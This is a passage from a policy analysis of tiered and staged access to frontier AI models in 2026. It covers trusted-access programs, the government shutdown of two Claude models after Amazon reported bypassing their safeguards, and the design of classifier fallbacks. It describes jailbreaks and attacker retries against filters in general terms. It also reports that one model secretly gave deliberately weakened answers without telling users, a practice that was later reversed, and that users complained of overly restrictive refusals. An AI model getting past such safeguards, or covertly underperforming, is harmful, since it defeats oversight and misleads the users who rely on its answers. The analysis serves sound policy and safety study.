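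The two state laws fit staged releases less well. Under both, a developer is deploying a model whether it gives it to one security company for everyday work or to a hundred million people. The full report is due at the first deployment, when the developer has the least evidence from real use. If the developer later widens access without substantially modifying the model, it doesn't have to produce a new report. Requiring an update whenever access grows past a stated size would solve this problem.

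Enforcement may also encourage vague findings. California requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that violations can bring fines of up to $1 million each, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. A company that published a detailed schedule linking evidence to access would make its violations easier to prove, so its lawyers might reasonably prefer a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

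### The cost of tiers and the pressure of competition

Every access tier needs staff to vet users, answer their questions and watch for misuse. Safeguards for a widely available tier also take substantial resources. In the month before it launched Claude Fable 5, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

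Users also bear some of the burden. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from a British defense and security think tank, reports that some security researchers did not understand what kind of access developers had given them. That makes their work harder to interpret, because a researcher who fails to get a dangerous answer may be testing a weak model or a strong one behind a safeguard.

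Competition reduces what a developer gains from moving slowly. Suppose a company plans to restrict a model for six months, but a rival will release an equally capable one without restrictions in four. For the last two months, the company loses customers while attackers can use the rival's model. RUSI finds that open-weight models have sharply narrowed the gap with closed models and that some are approaching frontier systems on cybersecurity benchmarks. Closed models still have an advantage in the most difficult kinds of attack, so waiting is still useful, especially for abilities that rivals lack.

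The argument from competition becomes dangerous when every company uses it. Each can say that its model adds little risk because others are already available, and the risk they all accept can rise with each release. Stelling and colleagues, who found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, warned that this practice could weaken standards across the industry.

Companies also have commercial reasons to keep tiers. RUSI points out that giving a government early access can help a company win contracts, and that a reputation as a trusted partner has value. The costs of running tiers are a good reason to have two or three instead of twenty. But Anthropic and OpenAI have both found it worthwhile to run several, so the costs are a poor reason to have only one.

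### Open weights cannot be recalled

With open weights, the developer faces a real yes or no, because it cannot withdraw or repair the copies on other people's computers.

How confident a developer needs to be before releasing a model depends on whether it can withdraw the model later. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the developer has wrongly found a model safe, and that a mistake would cause the same amount of harm in every month of use. If the model is hosted and the developer discovers the mistake and withdraws it after one month, the expected harm is 0.1 months' worth. If people use an open-weight version for two years, the expected harm is 2.4 months' worth, or 24 times as much. For the open-weight release to have the same expected harm as the hosted one, the chance of a mistake would have to be about 0.4%.

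Open weights are even riskier than the example suggests. Stelling and colleagues note that a developer may need new safeguards even if the model stays the same, because attackers may find new methods and people may build better supporting software. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to judge in advance both what people can do with the model now and what they will be able to do with it in a few years.

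Developers can gather better evidence in stages before they decide, but the final release still can't be undone. They can offer the model as a hosted service for six months, study how people misuse it, and have experts retrain a copy to see how easily the safeguards can be removed. They can also release smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, although each of those releases is permanent too.

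Some harm from hosted models is permanent too. If an attacker uses a model to design a biological weapon, withdrawing the model does not remove the weapon. Software companies can often fix a flaw that a model has helped attackers find, though they can't undo break-ins that happened before the fix. Irreversibility is therefore a stronger reason to be strict in findings on biological weapons than in findings on most cybersecurity abilities, even when the developer keeps the weights.

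Open weights also limit what governments can do. An order can stop a developer from supplying more copies, but it cannot remove the ones people already have. The US government was able to cut off users' access to two Claude models in June 2026 because both ran as hosted services.

### The June 2026 shutdown

Governments and companies sometimes make yes-or-no decisions because they have no practical way to make finer ones. That happened with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9 and which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards, including classifiers, and was open to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

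On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details.

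Anthropic received a written order at 5:21 p.m. The Commerce Department had used its export control powers to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the order did not require a general shutdown. But the order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models kept running.

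Even with a few more days, Anthropic might not have been able to separate users by nationality. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. It explains that many requests come from other companies' software or automated agents rather than a logged-in person. An American company's account may therefore carry requests from foreign employees or contractors. Anthropic already had two access tiers, but they were based on an organization's work and purpose, not on users' nationality.

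### The dispute over Amazon's findings

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how much danger Amazon had uncovered. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached parts of the underlying Mythos model that threatened national security. An administration official said other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the company could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access.

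Anthropic's first statement described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a specific codebase and fix its flaws, and said the model had found a few minor, known ones. On June 30, after reviewing the report with Amazon and the government, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But it said several less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit could reproduce it.

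Two security experts also doubted the government's case. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models.

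The comparison with other models is strong evidence that the results in Amazon's report were not specific to Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what else the same technique might have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities, and the government has not published technical evidence to the contrary.

An emergency stop can make sense when officials are unsure, because a company can restore a hosted model later if the alarm was false. But in this case a false alarm would do a lot of harm. Anthropic said the order recalled a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to other companies would essentially halt all new frontier releases. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) cites the cybersecurity researcher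 Peter Girnus, who argued that if a company keeps presenting its product as a weapon, a government will eventually agree.

### How access came back

The government began to restore access on June 26, when it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of US cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. This partial decision was possible because the users were a short list of known organizations that the government could approve as a group. Fable 5 had far too many users for that, so it stayed off even though it had more safeguards than Mythos 5.

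The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department said it could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected US organizations at first, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

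The main change to the safeguards was a new classifier. Anthropic says it blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that, after the return, some users complained that the model restricted coding tasks more than before and censored basic biology questions.

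Besides a way to sort users, the government and the company had lacked an agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
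- how easily other people can find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. With a shared scale, officials and the company could have seen which facts they disagreed about, though this would not have settled the dispute. The scale could also have supported a smaller response, such as blocking one kind of request while the investigation continued. Although the lack of such tools does not justify total bans, it explains why a partial ban became a total one.

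OpenAI, by contrast, began a phased release of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26. The company said Sol did not cross its risk threshold, presumably "Critical", since it had rated the model "High". But it acknowledged that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for phasing the release. At the government's request, it limited access to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved.

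OpenAI said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that appointees were choosing who got access with "No law. No process. No oversight." RUSI accepts reasonable arguments for tiers but asks who sets them, by what published criteria, and how someone refused access can appeal.

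## Limiting who gets access

A developer that is unsure how dangerous a model is can start by giving it to fewer people. Developers usually do this through trusted access, a tier open only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked. The best-known programs are for cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask a model for much the same things. For example, a defender often has to show that a flaw can be exploited before fixing it, and the request for that demonstration looks the same as an attacker's.

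### From application to removal

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak Access. A company applies by stating on a form who it is and what it plans to do with the models, and the person applying must show a government identity document. Under OpenAI's terms, giving false information on the form or failing to report a later change is a breach of contract.

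Individuals have to secure their accounts before OpenAI will check their identity. They need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID and "know your customer" checks, the kind that banks run on new clients.

OpenAI bases its decision on these checks, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity for others. Because the last factor is about benefit rather than risk, a trustworthy hobbyist may have a weaker case than a large software company.

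An approved customer may use the program only for authorized defensive work, on systems it owns or has permission to test. It can't share or sell its access. It must tell OpenAI if it suspects misuse and cover OpenAI's costs if a violation leads to claims from other people.

Approval also doesn't remove every safeguard. According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, an owner of an approved organization has to turn on Daybreak for a particular project, and an API request without the right setting gets the standard safeguards. Even with that setting, the model may refuse the request, or a separate safety system may block it.

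OpenAI can end a customer's access at its sole discretion and without a refund. Individuals also lose their approval if they turn off the extra account security or no longer have a valid key. They can apply again, but OpenAI doesn't guarantee readmission. Its support staff can't overturn or explain a failed identity check.

The identity check is fairly strong evidence of who the applicant is. The statement of purpose is much weaker evidence because it is only the applicant's word, though a false statement gives OpenAI grounds to remove the customer. Monitoring is the only step that shows what customers do with the model, and it can't start until OpenAI has let them in. OpenAI says it does not expect the program to prevent all misuse.

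### Glasswing, Daybreak and a program for biology

Anthropic took a narrower approach with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organizations Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch on April 7, 2026, that these organizations could scan open-source code as well as their own systems.

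On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many in industries such as power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company chose organizations on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model.

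OpenAI criticized this kind of selection in April, without naming Anthropic. Its *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argues that confining such models to a very small number of partners "misses the central challenge", because attackers will use whatever tools they can get. OpenAI wrote that "deployment is not binary" and preferred graduated tiers, with stricter vetting and monitoring for more powerful or more permissive models.

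OpenAI launched Daybreak the following month. CyberScoop describes three levels: GPT-5.5 for general use, the same model with Trusted Access for verified defenders, and GPT-5.5-Cyber for specialized work such as penetration testing, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. But models still refused requests from many defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). In August, OpenAI reorganized the program into two tiers above ordinary access. Daybreak Blue gave defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate safety systems that screen cybersecurity requests, and Daybreak Red gave them a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses less often.

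OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often models completed a set of advanced requests at each access tier, such as chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% for ordinary users and 2.0% in Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% in Daybreak Red. For these requests, nearly all the extra exposure comes from admitting users to Red. Blue is more useful for everyday defensive work that the screening systems would otherwise block by mistake.

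Anthropic has since begun taking applications too. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can apply through a Cyber Verification Program and biologists through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

Many scientists may not need the biology program, because the public version, Fable 5.2, does almost as well as Mythos 5.2 on a benchmark of scientific research tasks (74.6% versus 75.3%). Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. But a small average gap can matter a great deal to a researcher whose whole field falls within the blocked topics.

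| Program | Who can join | Number admitted | Who chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Organizations that many others depend on | About 50 in April 2026, about 200 after the June expansion | Anthropic |
| Daybreak | Individuals and organizations doing authorized defensive work | 2,000 organizations and workspaces by September 2026 | OpenAI |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Life sciences researchers | Not stated | Anthropic |
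| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | Selected OpenAI customers | About 20 in June 2026 | OpenAI and the US government |

### Astra's two routes to a wider public

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was over the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. It then widened access to the model and to the model's most dangerous abilities at different speeds.

OpenAI first gave a small group of "alpha testers" access to Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reports that the group included the US government and companies in the trusted access program, but OpenAI declined to name the organizations. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" to help defenders while giving attackers less chance to misuse it. That condition is a standard in Kaplow's sense,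 and outsiders can't use it to work out when access should expand.

Access to the version with standard safeguards expanded much faster. It went to a limited set of Daybreak organizations on September 3, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it "in the coming days".

By November, the less restricted version of Astra had reached Daybreak Red but not Blue, the tier through which OpenAI had planned to widen access to it. Blue users could choose between Astra with its standard safeguards and a less capable model that refused less, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI said it was still working on bringing them the less restricted Astra. It had planned for the second route, by contrast, to reach paying users within days of the launch.

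### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

The US government had a say in who could use GPT-5.6 Sol. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cybersecurity abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could choose those partners together with the government.

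The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves drugs in the United States.

OpenAI was ready to release Sol before the agencies had finished. Two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the government stepped in because Sol had "Mythos-like" abilities.

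The preview began on June 26 with about 20 customers, whom OpenAI had not named, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) states only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI proposed names and the government gave feedback. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the government approved customers one by one.

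OpenAI had found Sol to be below its "Critical" threshold. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still cited the jump in Sol's abilities and uncertainty about how people might use it as reasons for the phased release.

OpenAI thus linked how widely it gave access to doubts that its yes-or-no finding hadn't resolved. But the government had also asked for the limit, so we can't tell how much OpenAI would have restricted Sol based on its own doubts alone.

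OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether they interfered with legitimate work. A group of vetted partners can answer the second question much better than the first. If none of 20 customers misuses a model, the rate of misuse among similar customers could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). The people most likely to misuse it are also unlike vetted partners. OpenAI had to rely on red-teaming to learn how attackers might behave.

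OpenAI took part in the arrangement but objected to it, arguing that government control of access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

That release began on July 9, after 13 days. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated the model and that OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the commerce secretary, the treasury secretary and the national cyber director were involved in the approval. He described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them.

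A week later, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice developers had previously made. A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report.

### What the size of a tier rests on

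Evidence about a model helps a developer decide whether the model needs a restricted tier and how strict the checks should be, but it has not determined how many people get access. OpenAI found that Astra was more dangerous than Sol, yet it limited Sol to about 20 customers for nearly two weeks and planned to give Astra to paying users within days. Astra's stronger safeguards may justify the difference, and the government's request also explains much of it.

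Evidence about users mattered more in Glasswing. Anthropic looked at how much damage an attack on each organization could do and whether the organization could keep the model secure. These are good reasons to admit a particular organization, but they don't explain why the total should be 50 or 200. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cybersecurity tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, the expanded program covered 0.1% of them.

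In Daybreak, the number of people with access depends on how many apply and pass the checks. If the checks work equally well for every applicant, the average risk per user stays the same as the program grows, but the total risk increases. OpenAI has published no limit on the total.

The choice of 20 customers for Sol's preview seems to rest on neither kind of evidence. If each customer had 10,000 staff using the model, the preview would have reached 200,000 people. ChatGPT alone had more than 900 million weekly users in April, over 4,500 times as many. Two weeks of testing could reveal a serious fault in the safeguards, but it could hardly show that the risk per user was thousands of times lower than OpenAI had thought. The preview makes more sense as a pause for testing than as an attempt to match access to OpenAI's confidence.

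Better safeguards can expand a release more than better vetting can. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough to give everyone a model with the abilities of Mythos, and that it knew of no other developer that did. A week later, it released Claude Fable 5 with new safeguards. This expanded access from about 200 organizations to the general public, and Anthropic did not have to vet the new users.

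### How access leaks

People outside a trusted tier can gain access even if every approved customer passed the check honestly. Resold accounts are a familiar problem for online services. A verified person can sell a login or, if the login requires a physical key, pass other people's requests through the approved account. OpenAI's terms prohibit sharing and selling access, and its rules for government users also mention "proxying", or relaying requests for someone else. The company has to detect this from usage patterns, because the account looks legitimate.

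A company that passes the checks may give the work to contractors whom the developer has never vetted. OpenAI limits access to the customer's own personnel, and contractors working for governments may use the program only for the work that OpenAI approved. The developer still depends on the customer to enforce these rules.

OpenAI has also expanded access through security firms and consultancies, including IBM and CrowdStrike. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains that the approved firm keeps control of the model and its clients don't get direct access. This reduces the number of accounts to watch, but clients still receive the results, and a working attack written for one of them can be copied.

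The checks can also fail. OpenAI found a technical problem in its identity verification for Daybreak Blue, removed the affected individual accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologized for the disruption but did not say whether anyone had misused the access.

Leaks become much more likely as a tier grows. If each organization has a 0.5% chance of leaking access in a year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 organizations and 63% with 200. With 2,000 it is almost certain, and the developer should expect about 10 leaks a year. A program for 20 customers can reasonably aim for no leaks, but one the size of Daybreak has to assume some will happen and rely on finding them quickly.

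### Favored firms, small defenders and excluded countries

Trusted access gives some companies a commercial advantage as well as a security tool. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's largest technology companies, while their smaller competitors had to wait for access. One partner, Amazon, was also a major investor in Anthropic.

One reply is that so many people use these companies' products that fixing the products protects the public, including customers of the smaller competitors. This is a good argument for including the companies, but it doesn't explain why a smaller firm with equally important software should have to wait. Anthropic partly addressed that complaint in June by expanding access to vendors and nonprofits whose code many other organizations use.

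Small defenders also have less money and fewer specialists. OpenAI announced on September 3 that it would spend $1 billion over about six months on subsidized access, training and support, starting with US organizations such as water utilities, local governments and community banks. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) describes more than 35 products and services through which partners offer OpenAI's cybersecurity models. Many small hospitals and school districts couldn't run such models themselves, so they may benefit more from a security provider that uses the models than from an account of their own.

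Some defenders won't have access when they need it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was the victim of the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Forlini reports that the company tried to use Anthropic's models against the attack and turned to an open-source Chinese model when they refused. A trusted access program would have helped only if Hugging Face had joined before the attack. OpenAI accepts that its limits on Astra will also stop some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

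Location can exclude people regardless of how trustworthy they are. Daybreak isn't available in every region, and OpenAI won't approve anyone it can't verify under its current rules. When Mythos 5 returned after the June shutdown, only selected US organizations could use it.

Developers have security reasons for limiting access by country. They may have no reliable way to check identities in some countries, and some governments could force local companies to hand over access. But if the maintainer of a program used worldwide lives in an excluded country, its flaws may go unfixed for users in the United States as well. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they intend to expand access internationally.

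### Companies or governments as gatekeepers

When a company runs the access tiers, it can favor its own customers and investors, and rejected applicants may get no explanation. A government has no product to sell, but it can favor companies for political reasons. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Fortune that the US government was creating "a backdoor licensing regime" out of existing legal powers. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the regime "informal" and said it had no consistent rules.

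The framework required by the June order did little to address these criticisms. The administration presented it to leading AI companies in early August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the public could see neither the thresholds nor the list of trusted partners. A source said the framework covered closed models that were "state-of-the-art" and posed a national security risk, but that it defined neither term clearly.

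The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes confusion among companies that wanted to become trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Keeping the tests secret is defensible, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. Those reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners or to an appeals process, which the government could publish without revealing any test questions.

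The framework also appears to leave out open-weight models, including the Chinese ones that worry US officials most. This spares open-weight developers a review, but Nolan reports that some of them fear customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval.

Representative Lori Trahan, who had criticized the approvals in June, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI in public view. She co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would create a civilian-led federal framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, worries instead about government control and expects the current process to become "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the previous administration's rules.

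Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose that regulators or national AI safety institutes, rather than developers, run the tiers. The first tier, for learning, would be open to everyone and contain models with deliberately limited abilities. The second, for research and development, would require more identification and monitoring as models became more capable. The third would give vetted organizations recorded access to frontier models, whose weights nobody could download.

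The regulator would rate each system on four scales: its capability, how independently it acts, the consequences of failure in the areas where people use it, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating on any scale would determine the system's tier. If the developer had not yet shown that the system was safe, the regulator could allow only the narrowest access within that tier or temporarily move the system up a tier. The regulator could widen access once the developer supplied the missing evidence.

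Toh and Jain's rule treats doubt as a reason to restrict access, much like OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule, and taking the highest of four ratings makes it even stricter. If each scale had a 10% chance of wrongly indicating a higher tier, and the errors were independent, a system that belonged in a lower tier would have a 34% chance of being placed too high. The proposal would therefore need a good appeals process and a regulator with enough expertise to correct its mistakes.

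Independent regulators would have less commercial reason than developers to favor particular customers, and published criteria would show rejected applicants what they had to prove. But regulators would have the same lack of evidence about how many people they could safely admit. They would also depend on developers for much of their information, since developers hold the records of how people use their models.

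## Limiting what the model will do

A developer can also give unvetted users access to a powerful model by limiting what the model will do for them. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, and OpenAI used a version of this approach for GPT-6 Astra.

### One set of weights, two products

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable 5 has classifiers that stop it from answering certain kinds of requests. Mythos 5, which is offered to vetted users, runs without some of these classifiers.

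Because the classifiers are separate from the weights, Anthropic can switch them off one field at a time without training a new model. Cyber defenders in Project Glasswing got the model without its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic planned to give biomedical researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones.

The gap between the two products can be large. In September, Anthropic tested the next version, Mythos 5.1, on known flaws in the Firefox browser, and the model wrote a working exploit in 245 of 250 attempts. The company reported no such score for Fable 5.1 because the classifiers fired consistently on all its cybersecurity tests and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Fable 5.1 therefore performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on these tasks.

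This helps a developer that has doubts. Anthropic could not be sure how people would misuse the new model's hacking ability, but it had some experience of what people do with Opus 4.8 because that model was already public.

### From request to fallback

At launch, the classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train another. Anthropic included distillation because someone could use it to copy much of Fable's ability into a model without safeguards.

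If a pharmacology student uploads a paper on snake venom and asks Fable a question about it, the classifiers check both the paper and the question. They also check web search results and anything the system has stored from earlier conversations, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A user can therefore trigger a block with text that someone else wrote.

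The cybersecurity filter for Fable 5.1 works in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines only the flagged exchanges, and the system combines the two results to determine whether to block.

If the system blocks the student's request, it runs the request again on an Opus model in the same conversation. At launch this was always Opus 4.8, but biology and chemistry requests now go to Claude Opus 5. The student sees a notice about the switch and a label showing which model answered. The conversation stays with Opus until the student switches back, and the filter may fire again if the flagged text is still in the conversation. Opus has its own safeguards and may also refuse the request.

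Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation. Customers who use Fable through the API get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

### The evidence at launch

Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. It also ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find faults. Participants spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behavior instead of a single narrow task. Outside red-teaming organizations had not found one either, although the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a brief first round of testing.

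If testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate, finding none in 1,000 hours means the rate could still be as high as about one every 330 hours (at 95% confidence). Ten people working full time would put in 330 hours within a week. Skilled attackers might need less time, as the institute's progress suggests.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them so slow and difficult to find that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. The 1,000 hours are reasonable evidence for that more modest goal.

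### Thousands of flags for each attacker

Malicious sessions are so rare that even a filter that catches nearly all of them will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose Fable handles 10 million sessions, of which 100 are malicious, and the filter flags 5% of all sessions, including 95 of the malicious ones. A flag then raises the chance that a session is malicious from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,300, but 99.98% of the 500,000 flagged sessions are still harmless.

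The response to a flag therefore has to be mild. If Anthropic closed every flagged account, it would lose thousands of legitimate customers for each attacker it removed. An employee who spent five minutes on each flagged session would need about 440 hours to find one attacker.

A fallback costs users much less than a refusal. If an innocent user loses $1 worth of time when Opus answers instead of Fable, the filter costs users about $5,300 for each attacker it catches, which is well worth it if it prevents a serious cyberattack. If the filter refused instead, and each refusal cost the user $50, the total would be about $260,000 per attacker. A more precise filter would reduce the problem but not remove it. If it flagged only 0.1% of sessions and caught the same 95 attackers, it would still flag about 105 sessions for each attacker.

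The drawback of a mild response is that the attacker can try again. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, but repeated tries do help attackers, so developers also need to look for patterns across many sessions. Anthropic introduced 30-day data retention with Fable 5 partly for this purpose.

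### A limit that users could not see

People can try again more easily if they know that a filter has caught them. At launch, Fable 5 had a further limit, on requests about building advanced AI systems, and users got no notice of it. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable answered such requests itself but with deliberately reduced ability. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called it "shockingly hostile" to do this without telling the user.

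Anthropic changed the policy within days. In a statement that Willison (2026) quoted on June 11, the company said that visible safeguards take time to get right because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly, with very few harmless requests flagged by mistake. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. It now visibly redirects requests of this kind to Opus.

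Hidden limits are especially bad when most of the people they affect are innocent. A researcher who gets a poor answer may conclude that an idea doesn't work, or that the model is weak, and has no reason to report a mistake. Anthropic uses reports of wrongly blocked requests to narrow its safeguards, but only users who know they were blocked can send those reports.

*Behold Mythos!* also raises an objection that applies to the visible version. Anthropic has a commercial motive for limiting this kind of help, because some people who build AI systems compete with it, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of the limit is about safety.

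### Stricter limits for some accounts

A developer can also set different limits for different accounts. For ordinary users, GPT-6 Astra will review code for security problems and patch them, but it refuses to create a proof-of-concept exploit, a demonstration that an attacker could use a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that OpenAI assesses as higher risk. OpenAI trained the model itself to apply these adjustable limits.

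The base rates support this approach. Suppose accounts that show signs of risk produce 1% of the 10 million sessions and include 50 of the 100 attackers. A session from these accounts is then 50 times as likely as the average session to be malicious. Even a very strict filter, which flagged 20% of their sessions and caught 49 of the 50 attackers, would flag only about 410 sessions for each attacker it caught.

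But legitimate security work can make an account look risky, since a penetration tester's requests resemble an attacker's. OpenAI didn't specify in its launch announcements which signs it uses or a way to contest the assessment. A user who doesn't know about the assessment may mistake the stricter refusals for Astra's normal behavior, which is similar to the problem Anthropic had with its hidden limit.

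Astra also became harder for everyone to jailbreak. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got past the model's own refusals fell from 41% to 8.5%. If classifiers stopped 90% of those requests, less than 1% of the total would get through, though a jailbreak that beats one layer may well be more likely than average to beat the next.

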